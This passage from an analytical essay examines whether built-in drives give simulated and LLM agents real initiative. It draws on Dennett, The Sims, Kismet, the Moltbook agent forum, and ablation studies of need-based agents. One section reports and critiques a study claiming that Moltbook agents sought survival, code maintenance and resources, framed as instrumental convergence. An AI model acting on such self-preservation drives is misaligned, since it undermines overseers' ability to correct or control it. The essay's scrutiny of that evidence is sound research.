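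They can still ask what prompted a particular revision. If Alice lowered her need for company after a month of unanswered phone calls, the change would at least come from her own history. If the designer lowered it because her calls made the simulation too expensive to run, the change would serve the designer, even if Alice was then content to spend an evening alone.

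## The view that observers supply the initiative

A third view of built-in drives is that observers supply the initiative. On this view, the character who gets up for an apple at 3 pm looks self-motivated mainly because people are quick to see purpose in movement and routine, so even a very simple drive can give that impression. The view starts from how people use verbs such as "eat" and "decide". Park and colleagues warned readers that these verbs were only shorthand when applied to the characters in Smallville, but most people use them without any warning, and for much simpler things.

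### A film of two triangles and a disc

The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film and asked them to write down what happened. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Only one student described the film in purely geometric terms. The others described living beings, usually people, and many wrote of a bully who chases a couple around a house. A second group answered questions about the shapes' personalities and largely agreed that the large triangle was aggressive.

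That agreement suggests that the viewers were responding to something in the movements, such as which shape moved first and which ones touched. But the motives they saw also affected which shape they thought caused a movement. When one shape follows another around the house, the shape behind may seem to be chasing the other and causing it to flee, or the shape in front may seem to be leading. The film is the same in both cases, so a judgment about who started something can depend on a motive the viewer has already assumed.

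The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film did not initiate their movements, because the two researchers moved cardboard cutouts between frames. By contrast, a stored number changed before the character with the apple got up. The film shows that the appearance of purpose is weak evidence for a drive, but it does not rule one out.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of this view, in works including *True Believers* (1981) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought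 to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Almost nobody can predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can often guess that it will save its queen.

Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and in detail, because there is nothing more to having them. He therefore rejected the conclusion that they exist only in the eye of the observer. Observers can choose which stance to take, but their choice doesn't determine whether it works. By contrast, someone could say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

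In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett compared beliefs and desires to patterns in data. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every data point, and anyone who fails to notice the pattern misses something. "She is hungry" may describe such a pattern if it sums up much of what a character does in an afternoon.

Dennett attributed a few simple beliefs and desires to a thermostat, but he explained that they amount to little because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing about the device ties its "too cold" state to rooms. As a system gains more sensors and more ways of responding, fewer interpretations fit it. The hunger score in Humanoid Agents is similar to the thermostat, because only the words in the prompt connect the number to food.

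John Searle, another philosopher, objected that some things merely behave as if they had desires. Water has no desires, though it runs downhill as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Dennett could reply that gravity is enough to predict where the water will go, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing, as with the lectern.

The same test gives different results for different parts of the 3 pm snack. The design stance is better for predicting when the character will reconsider her plan, because someone who knows the fullness score, decay rate and threshold can forecast this more precisely than someone who thinks of her as hungry. Thinking of her as hungry works well for predicting that she will then choose an apple over a nap, and the code outside the language model is little help there. Dennett's account therefore supports talk of hunger mostly as an explanation of which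 activity the model selects.

### The Sims and Kismet

Computer games produced believable hungry characters long before language models could. In *The Sims* (2000), the members of a household eat, wash and look for company when the player gives them no orders. The game developer Robert Zubek explained the method in *Needs-Based AI* (2010). Each object in the house lists what a character can do with it and how much each action would add to each need, which Zubek calls advertising. The character scores the advertised actions and chooses one, with no other information about what a refrigerator is for.

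One of Zubek's scoring formulas adds up, over all the needs,

score = A(current level) − A(future level), with A(x) = 10 / x

Suppose that needs run from 0 to 100, a meal adds 30 points of fullness, and television adds 30 points of fun.

| | Fullness | Fun | Score for a meal | Score for television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meal | 20 | 40 | 10/20 − 10/50 = 0.30 | 10/40 − 10/70 = 0.11 |
| After the meal | 50 | 40 | 10/50 − 10/80 = 0.08 | 10/40 − 10/70 = 0.11 |

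The character eats and then turns on the television. Both actions add 30 points, so counting points alone would rank them equally. Dividing by the need's current level makes the same 30 points count for more when the need is low. Zubek also suggests picking at random among the best few actions, because a character who always takes the top one looks robotic. This randomness is for the player's benefit and doesn't help the character meet her needs.

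Two subtractions are enough to produce what a player sees as a woman having supper and settling down for the evening. The intentional stance still works on her, because a player who thinks she is hungry will correctly predict that she is about to eat. But she can only perform actions that objects in the house advertise.

The robot Kismet's drives worked partly through observers' responses. Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a mechanical head with large eyes and movable ears and lips, at MIT in the late 1990s. It had three drives, for people, toys and rest. Each drive had a middle range that counted as satisfied. When Kismet was alone, the social drive drifted toward one end, and the robot looked sad or called out. When someone came too close or moved too fast, the drive moved toward the other end, and Kismet turned away.

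Kismet had no arms or legs, so it couldn't fetch a toy or go and find company. It depended on someone seeing its expression, taking it to be lonely and coming over. The observer almost literally supplied the action that satisfied the drive. But the observer was responding to a real state of the robot, because a stored value had drifted out of range and company would bring it back.

### Moltbook and the heartbeat timer

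Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and humans can only watch, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its accounts were discussing their own consciousness, announcing a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Moltbook is a much larger test than a film of triangles of how readily people see initiative, but it is harder to interpret because some of the accounts may have had initiative.

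Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to the files, web browser and messaging apps on its owner's computer. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the UN University Campus Computing Centre, explains that OpenClaw had a heartbeat that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent read a checklist, decided whether anything needed doing, and either acted or confirmed that all was well. The Centre regards such systems as a new wave of AI that "runs without being summoned".

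At each heartbeat, the model in OpenClaw is still acting on a request, though a timer sends it instead of the owner. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents on desktop computers, reproduces the text that OpenClaw sent to the model each time. The text instructs the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly and reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. It arrives as a user message, just as a request from the owner would.

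Moltbook also supplied much of the checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that joined the forum received an instruction to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. From then on, the agent regularly downloaded a list of steps from the forum's server, such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The list included encouragement to "be the friend who shows up".

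OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes the replacement as an ordinary scheduled job, which the owner can edit or delete. A new installation comes with one such job, named "Proactive check" and set to run every 30 minutes.

### Sorting accounts by the gaps between their posts

If a timer starts an agent's activity, its posts should come at fairly even intervals, while a human who prompts the agent now and then should produce uneven ones. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this idea to separate the two. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

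coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, scores 1.3. Li counted scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1.0 as signs of human influence.

Li collected posts from 55,932 accounts over the forum's first two weeks. Of these accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times and could be classified. Among those, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% irregular, and 29.9% in between.

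Li then looked for the first appearance of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but Li attributed the theme to humans because it fell from 0.43% of content to 0.06% after an outage that required owners to log their agents in again. Affectionate talk of "my human" matched a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions. Li found the origin of the sixth theme, a secret language for agents, unclear, although The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that humans staged a viral post about one by exploiting the site's poor security.

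The result about viral themes is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the six first posters had posted often enough to classify. If those four had been drawn at random from all classifiable accounts, the chance that none was regular would have been about even (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The fall in use of "my human" after the outage is also ambiguous. The phrase became about a quarter as common, but Li attributed this to a disruption to the forum's suggestions rather than to humans losing interest.

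Li relies mainly on the outage to confirm that timing reveals human involvement. A security breach took Moltbook offline, and every agent's login stopped working. Li gives the length as about 44 hours, though the published start and end times are about 68 hours apart. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, against 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li contradicts this elsewhere, attributing a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents coming back before the human operators did.

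The outage could also have made regular agents look irregular. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the gap the outage caused. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for two days before the outage and two days after it. With the outage gap included, it would score about 1.4 if the outage lasted 44 hours and about 1.9 if it lasted 68, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced. Nearly all accounts that posted both before the outage and soon after it would have such a gap. If Li left these gaps in, most of the early returners would have looked irregular whether or not a human was prompting them.

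A change to the timer causes a similar problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on February 5, in the middle of Li's two weeks, Moltbook shortened the interval in its checklist from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly on schedule for two days under the old interval and one day under the new one would still score about 1.2.

### Irregular timing without a human

The philosopher Holly Lewis accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but denies that irregular posting proves there is a human author. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that an agent may wake outside its schedule because another agent mentions it. It may also miss a turn because its owner's laptop is off or its owner has run out of paid model use, or it can wake on time and decide not to post.

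Lewis found accounts that were irregular and almost certainly automated. One of them, eudaemon_0, produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. It once posted two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same combination among the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their study. All but one were irregular, although they typically acted every few minutes or faster. Both studies show that software can act in bursts, but their figures don't directly contradict Li's, because they included comments and Li used only posts.

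Lewis's evidence may affect consciousness, one of Li's viral themes. The first post about consciousness in Li's data discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li thought it consistent with careful human writing. This is probably the error-correction post that Lewis attributes to an agent called Dominus. On the same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No human typed that comment, but a human could still have told Dominus to talk about consciousness.

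Other tests give very different estimates. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's cutoff to another sample of Moltbook agents and marked 20.1% as human-influenced. A separate test, based on signs of human habits such as posting very little at night, marked 8.8%. Estimates range from 8.8% to 54.8%, so the share of human-influenced agents on Moltbook is still unknown.

The meaning of "human-influenced" is also unclear. A human might write a post and publish it under an agent's name, ask an agent to write about a subject, or write the instructions that the agent follows for weeks. The timing of posts might reveal the first two but not the third. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that Moltbook agents are closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because their owners' files specify what they believe and which topics they discuss. In *Behavioral Determinants of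 Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents on Moltbook worked through a seven-step checklist every 20 minutes, and researchers restarted failed sessions by hand. The restarts would make the agents' timing less regular without giving them new ideas, and even an agent with perfectly regular timing would still be following the researchers' checklist.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such instructions by comparing activity before and after Moltbook changed its files. Around March 1, the forum rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts fell by 48%, from about 33,900 a day to 17,600. But daily posts had more than doubled the week before, from about 12,200, so some of the fall may have been that surge fading. In the new checklist, Moltbook also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with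 upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The instructions probably did influence how much the agents posted, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

### Survival drives in the titles of posts

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) saw new drives emerging on the same forum. (This is Lingyao Li, not Ning Li, who studied the timing.) In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, they analyzed 122,438 posts from Moltbook's first days and report that agents treated code maintenance and financial independence as necessary for their continued existence. They connect this to instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will tend to seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal. In their view, the drive emerged from the agents' "desire to sustain the self they have constructed", without anyone programming it.

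If they are right, an agent can acquire a need that no designer gave it. That would be a strong reply to the claim that drives are always the designer's goals. But the evidence for the themes comes from the titles of posts. A program sorted the titles into 150 clusters, and two of the researchers read each cluster's keywords and some examples, then named it. They called one cluster "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement" (karma is the forum's points system). The titles in a cluster share vocabulary, but the researchers added the word "seek". Heider and Simmel's students similarly wrote that the large triangle was chasing the small one.

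Li and colleagues say they are using Dennett's intentional stance, and they don't claim that the agents are conscious. By Dennett's standard, though, they would need to show that attributing a desire to survive predicts something that simpler explanations don't. An agent that writes about keeping its code running may want to continue, or its owner may have set it up to maintain code. Similarly, when an agent promotes a cryptocurrency, either the agent or its owner may want resources. For cryptocurrency, the owner's wishes are often the likelier explanation, since Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that 64.1% of posts in Moltbook's largest community were automated commands for creating tokens.

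A better test would let agents protect themselves in ways that interfere with their assigned work, without mentioning survival in their instructions. Posts on a forum can't provide this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every account as an autonomous agent, although some may not have been. If many weren't, part of the apparent drive to survive belongs to the people running the accounts.

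### A timer and a counter

Some definitions of an agent, such as the Centre's "runs without being summoned", depend on the kind of activity that impressed Moltbook's visitors. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts reactive systems, which respond only to explicit inputs, with proactive ones, which can start actions because of internal goals or scheduled tasks, so a schedule alone is enough for a system to count as proactive.

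A very small program would therefore qualify. Suppose it stores a fullness value of 5 and subtracts one point every five hours. When the value reaches 3, the program sends its owner the message "I'm hungry, so I'm going to get an apple" and resets the value to 5. It contains only a timer, a counter and one sentence, yet it sends the message every ten hours without anyone telling it to at the time. Requiring a built-in need wouldn't exclude this program, because it also has a set point, a decay rate and a threshold.

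Under this criterion, the same language model is also part of an agent when the heartbeat is on and a tool when it is off, although its parameters haven't changed. A coding assistant that starts only on request would count as a tool even if it then worked for hours and chose hundreds of steps, while the program with the apple would count as an agent.

Real agents can meet the criterion while showing little initiative of any other kind. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents that had heartbeats and scheduled jobs. The agents could have written the next steps toward a goal into their own checklists and continued at each heartbeat, but they very rarely did. They usually asked their human operators for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Technical faults may have contributed at first, but the paper reports no cases of agents using their heartbeats this way without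 explicit instructions even after the setup was fixed.

The best defense of the criterion "acts without being told" is that it helps people make decisions about fail-safes and was never meant to identify where initiative comes from. Meeting it does not prove that an agent is self-motivated. A person who requests an action can usually check the result, but there may be nobody watching when a timer starts one. An OpenClaw agent can send emails and run commands while its owner is asleep, and a bad email does the same damage whether the agent had a purpose of its own or was working through a checklist. Even a heater that switches itself on needs a safety cutoff more than one that somebody lights by hand and sits beside.

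Defenders could also make the criterion stricter by asking whether the agent can affect its own timer. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents work on open-ended problems, a heartbeat makes each agent reflect after every attempt at a solution. An agent can change this to every third attempt, or add a new kind of heartbeat with its own prompt. The timing of the next reflection then depends partly on the model's decisions, which is never true of the program with the apple. Choosing to do nothing could count too. In software for AI companions, *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found a heartbeat prompt that offers the model exploration, creation, contacting someone or rest. The timer still determines when the model chooses, and the designer wrote the list, but the model can choose not to act.

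Outside observers would have trouble applying the stricter version, because a change of timer and a human prompt can look the same in a list of posts. *MoltNet* (2026) found that Moltbook agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. The agents may have responded to the upvotes, or owners may have taken more interest in an agent that was doing well. The agent's settings and prompt history would help show which, but the forum displayed neither.

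Dennett's approach is more useful for predicting what an agent does once it is awake. On February 4, another account announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with it. Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 denied this in one of its regular bulletins and warned readers about false claims of identity. A timer might explain why a bulletin appeared that evening, but it wouldn't predict the denial. Somebody who thought of eudaemon_0 as wanting other agents to trust it could easily have predicted the denial. Being able to predict the denial doesn't show whose purpose it served. Lewis notes that eudaemon_0's interest in trust closely matched its work building a security tool for its owner.

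## What changes when the drives are removed

Removing an agent's drive variables should change its behavior a great deal if the drives produce that behavior, but the agent should look almost as purposeful without them if observers supply most of its apparent initiative. Watching an agent that has drives can't show which is true. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the general point that seeing a pattern in a simulation doesn't identify the rule that produced it, so researchers have to change something and measure the effect. The Humanoid Agents experiments changed the needs' starting values but never included a day without needs. Three later studies removed all or part of a set of drives.

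### Four needs in a simulated Tokyo

*CitySim* simulates 1,000 characters living in and around Tokyo. Each character has a score between 0 and 1 for four needs: food, energy, safety and company. A language model sets the scores in the morning and adjusts them after each activity. Between these updates, the scores fall at a steady rate. A need counts as unmet at 0.3 for food and energy, and at 0.2 for safety and company. The program adds the most pressing need to the character's description, and the character may then interrupt its plan.

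The designers removed five parts of the system one at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated how human-like the characters' behavior was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Part removed | Activities | Dialogue | Travel | Reactions to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| Needs | 3.55 | 3.82 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| Personal description | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.58 |
| Planning in stages | 3.72 | 3.85 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
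| Long-term goals | 3.80 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 |
| Beliefs about places | 3.85 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

Removing the needs caused the largest drop in scores for activities (0.82 points) and reactions to events (0.59). Removing the personal description caused drops almost as large (0.77 and 0.51). The standard deviations for these scores are about 0.2, so there is little reason to rank needs above personal descriptions.

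The drops also overlap. For activities, the five drops add up to 3.33 points, which would leave a score of about 1 with all five parts removed, yet the much simpler Smallville design scored 3.11 with the same judge. Some overlap is expected because the needs influence the characters' long-term goals. The program also stores the most pressing need in the personal description, so removing the description may have removed a need such as hunger too.

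Having needs does not guarantee a high rating. Humanoid Agents, which has five needs, scored 3.30 for activities, lower than CitySim scored without any needs.

All these figures are scores given by a language model. The characters run on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, and the designers admit that this could inflate the scores. They compared the characters' days with Japan's 2021 national time-use survey and their journeys with real travel records, but didn't repeat those comparisons with the needs removed.

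### A week of movements in Beijing

In *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025) compared simulated agents, with and without a motivation module based on Maslow's theory, against a week of movement records for 159 people in Beijing.

In this module, hunger and tiredness build up over time and fall when the agent acts to relieve them. The language model adjusts the needs for safety and company after events such as a social rejection. Once a need is active, the model proposes several actions and rates each on how much the agent likes it, how much other people would approve and how feasible it is. The program picks the action with the highest weighted total. In one of the paper's examples, cooking at home scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and ordering a delivery scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the agent cooks if the weights are equal.

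The published results are errors, so lower numbers mean a closer match to the real people.

| Measure | Error with motivation | Error without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely the agent travels | 0.023 | 0.371 | 16.1 |
| Places visited per day | 0.038 | 0.433 | 11.4 |
| Intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.171 | 2.3 |
| Similarity of intention sequences | 0.094 | 0.392 | 4.2 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Yan and colleagues give two different summaries of the effect. In the abstract, they report that removing any of the design's three modules increases errors by 1.5 to 3.2 times, but in the introduction they give a figure of up to ten times for removing motivation. The figures are easier to reconcile if they measure the increase in error as a multiple of the original error. The error for intention sequences rose by 0.298, which is 3.2 times the original 0.094, and the error for places visited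 rose by 0.395, or about ten times the original 0.038. But the error for how widely the agent travels rose by 15 times its original value, which is above the range in either summary. It is safer to rely on the individual results, in which errors were between about 2 and 16 times as large without motivation. The highest ratios are partly due to the full agent's errors being tiny.

The two travel measures depend directly on where people went. The two intention measures are less direct, because the records contain times and kinds of places, and someone presumably had to infer each person's intentions from them.

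The ablation may also overstate the contribution of needs. The planner normally starts from an active need, so removing the motivation module also removed the planner's usual input. An agent given sensible goals from another source might have done much better.

### Taking an emotional state apart

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, gave 25 characters in a Smallville-style town a continuous emotional state and then removed separate parts of it. The state consists of three numbers between −1 and 1: pleasure, arousal (how energized the character is) and dominance (how much in control). All three start at 0. They change after each round of conversation and when the character reflects on recent events, and otherwise they fade:

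later state = current state × 2^(−minutes passed / 120)

Unlike hunger, a character's emotion weakens over time. If an argument leaves the character's pleasure at −0.8 at noon and nothing else happens, it will be −0.4 at 2 pm and −0.2 at 4 pm.

The program normally finds the three closest matches to these numbers among 264,705 speech recordings that people had labeled for emotion. The model turns the labels into a short description, which goes into the prompt in place of the numbers.

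Fu and colleagues ran four ablations on a single model, Kimi K2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge:

- Cutting the emotional state off from memory and from what the characters say lowered the score for emotional continuity by 1.72 points out of 10.
- Giving the model the raw numbers without a description lowered continuity by 1.94.
- Stopping emotions from fading lowered believability by 1.22.
- Skipping the match with speech recordings lowered believability by 1.41.

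Scores for empathy and for following social rules improved in all four cases. Fu and colleagues regard the full system's lower score on social rules as a sign of realism, since people's emotions also override their manners. That may be right, but hardly any result could count against the emotional state if higher scores are treated as improvement and lower ones as realism.

Even the direction of these effects is uncertain. Fu and colleagues define the published differences as the full system's score minus the ablated system's, but they also say that negative values favor the full system, which contradicts that definition. The results above use the second interpretation, as their discussion does. On that interpretation, the score for emotional appropriateness rose by 1.61 when emotions didn't fade. The full system had scored 8.80 in the main experiment with the same model and judge, so the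 new score would be 10.41, which is above the maximum of 10.

The ablations may have used a separate, smaller set of conversations with a lower starting score. Every published difference matches a multiple of 1/18 or 1/17 rounded to two decimal places, as it would if the judge gave whole-number scores to 18 or 17 conversations. With samples that small, a few unusual conversations could account for much of any one difference.

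Cutting emotion off from memory and speech changed believability by only 0.11 points, which is small in either direction. This ablation came closest to removing emotion altogether, since the other three left the characters with an emotion that still affected them.

Graduate-level linguists also scored some of the conversations, and their scores largely agreed with Claude's. But they were judging how human the simulated conversations seemed, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't checked their results against real populations.

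### More realistic is not more self-starting

The Beijing experiment is good evidence that simulated needs can make an agent's movements more realistic. Yan and colleagues also write that motivation shapes "whether and why an agent initiates a behavior". But their agents still formed intentions and traveled without the motivation module. The needs inferred from those intentions rose and fell irregularly, while the full agent's needs peaked at regular times of day. Removing the module also worsened the number of intentions less than any other measure.

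The planner in *CitySim* explains how this can happen. It schedules sleep and work first each day, then activities like meals and washing. Removing hunger stops it from interrupting the plan, but lunch stays on the schedule. After an early start, hunger might move lunch forward by half an hour. A judge could rightly find that more human, but the character would have eaten anyway.

A system without built-in needs can also produce realistic behavior. Yan and colleagues compared their agents with Act2Loc, a conventional program that generates artificial travel records. Act2Loc's errors were 0.024 for how widely people travel and 0.042 for places visited, almost as low as those of the agents with needs.

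Some measures of quality improve as activity declines. Gong and colleagues simulated ten people for 60 days, then simulated the next two weeks twice, once with the full system and once with no new long-term goals being created. In the second week, the characters without new goals had no active project 30% of the time, compared with 1% in the full system. Their new strands of activity averaged 2.0 actions, down from 8.7. One character, Mei, went from arranging cover for breaks to taking repeated breaks. Yet the score for how well the characters' behavior followed from their history rose from 53.6 to 58.5, perhaps because a character who attempts less has fewer chances to be inconsistent.

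Gong and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they removed goals rather than decaying needs. Even so, a score that rises while characters run out of projects is a poor measure of initiative.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses a measure closer to the question, the share of agents still waiting for a reward at each minute. When the researchers removed a "hedonic drive", more agents held out, whether or not they could see what the others were doing. The drive therefore affected when agents acted, which the ratings of realism don't measure. But removing the agents' personas made even more of them hold out, and with both removed, nearly all waited to the end. The experiment also gave the agents the choice between giving in and waiting, so the drive didn't have to give them something to do.

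### If eating stopped relieving hunger

An ablation can show that eating depends on a hunger score, but not that the agent eats in order to become less hungry. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a sharper test for that, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

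Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left. A mouse that just likes turning right will carry on as before. The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change, for example through repeated attempts.

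The same test could be run on hunger by changing the simulation so that eating no longer affects fullness and resting raises it by as much as eating did. None of the three ablation studies did this, so the outcomes below are predictions based on how each kind of system works.

Suppose a character follows a fixed rule of eating whenever her fullness is 3 or lower. After the change, food no longer raises her fullness, so she keeps eating at every step even as it falls from 3 to 0. She fails the test, and she spends so much more time eating than before that an observer might conclude food had become more important to her.

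Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same reasoning supports the view that the drive of the character with the fixed rule serves the designer's goals.

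**A prompted model.** D2A's language model also judges how activities affect Alice, so the researchers would first have to stop it from reducing her hunger after meals. Her next action would then depend on her prompt. She would probably keep cooking eggs until the prompt included a record of breakfasts that hadn't helped, and even then the model might have her eat a bigger meal or call a doctor before it tried rest. If the prompt explained the new rule, a capable model would probably have her rest at once. But if the program later deleted the record or the explanation, she would go back to cooking eggs, because the model's parameters had never changed.

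Keramati and Gutkin's learning agent would probably pass, but not immediately. In the earlier soup example, its expected reward for a bowl at a fullness of 4 had reached 3.2. The actual reward is now 0, and each bowl moves the expected reward 40% of the way there, so the first bowl lowers it to 1.92. A rest brings the reward of 5 that soup used to bring, so one rest raises the expected reward for resting from 0 to 2. After one bowl and one rest, the agent would therefore prefer resting.

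It has to try resting first, though. If hunger doesn't build up in the meantime, the reward it expects from soup approaches 0 but never falls below it, so a learner that always took the option with the highest expected reward would never discover that resting works. It needs to experiment now and then. It must also still be learning. Kenton and colleagues note that a program trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally won't adapt, and they count the training process as the agent instead.

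Alice is hard to classify because her model is frozen but her behavior can still change. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton's 2022 post introducing the paper, Ryan Carey objected that the test can't identify agents until someone decides what counts as a policy, and doubted that there is an objectively right answer. Alice fails the test if her policy is how the model turns prompts into text, because that hasn't changed. If her policy is what she does when she is hungry, it has changed, and she passes as long as the record of her meals reaches the prompt. The second interpretation seems better for a simulated agent, because Alice consists of both the model and the program around it.

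Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied to Carey that a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted these with "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By that standard, the learner is closer to a proper agent than the fixed rule.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the test gives only a yes or a no. They measure instead how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a hungry character can either eat or read, and eats 80% of the time. While eating works, the assumption that she wants to be full gives a score of

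0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19

where random choices would score 0 and perfectly consistent ones 0.69. If neither eating nor reading affects her fullness, her score is 0 even if she eats just as often, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect. Her score therefore drops as soon as the food stops working, whether she is about to try something else or will go on eating forever. They suggest that measuring a system under changed conditions might separate its true goals from ones that only fit its usual circumstances, but they leave this to future work.

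A character who kept eating might also have a different goal, such as enjoying the taste. Changing the taste as well would help check this.

The learner's switch from soup to rest would show that it was pursuing fullness, but not whose purpose fullness served. Kenton and colleagues explain that their method can identify a goal only among the variables the researcher includes. If the real goal is missing, the method labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal. A researcher who leaves out the designer's wish for lifelike characters could therefore conclude that the agent's final goal is fullness.

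## What agents do with no drives and no task

Removing an agent's needs leaves the rest of its design in place, which in *CitySim* includes a schedule of meals and sleep. Other researchers have studied agents built without a hunger score, a mood or a plan, and told them they could do what they liked. Some of these agents sit idle or repeat themselves, as we would expect if agents need built-in drives to get started, but others find plenty to do.

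### Ten cycles with no assignment

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each, with ten cycles per run. During a cycle, the model could save notes for later cycles and send messages to a human operator, who answered but usually didn't start conversations. The model couldn't run code. At the end of each cycle, the program called the model again and gave it the closing note it had written to itself.

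Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent set up a project and worked through it, in four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it philosophized about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophical inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
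| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent started with how ants find their routes. It came up with a "negative pheromone" that marks paths to avoid, wrote an algorithm based on the idea, and spent its last cycle finding four bugs in its own code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would open its ninth cycle with a message to the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself and treated the failed prediction as a finding. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced, and moved on to whether it was conscious.

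The model clearly affected which pattern a run showed. If the 18 labels were shuffled randomly, three or more models would show a single pattern across all their runs less than 2% of the time. But Szeider doesn't report having anyone sort the runs without knowing which model produced them, and the line between experimenting on oneself and philosophizing about oneself isn't sharp. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, between 0 and 0.2. Low settings make repeated runs of one model more alike, but they don't explain why the models differed from one another. Even at 0, Grok 4 produced all three patterns.

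None of these agents had a drive variable, but the prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". Exploring was therefore close to an assigned task, and the agents chose only the subject.

The operator sometimes influenced that choice too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent picked emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent's closing thoughts on finitude came after the operator mentioned being mortal. The two Claude models sent the operator about eight messages per run, but o3 sent fewer than one, so its ant topic probably didn't come from the operator.

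### Thirty hours on an island

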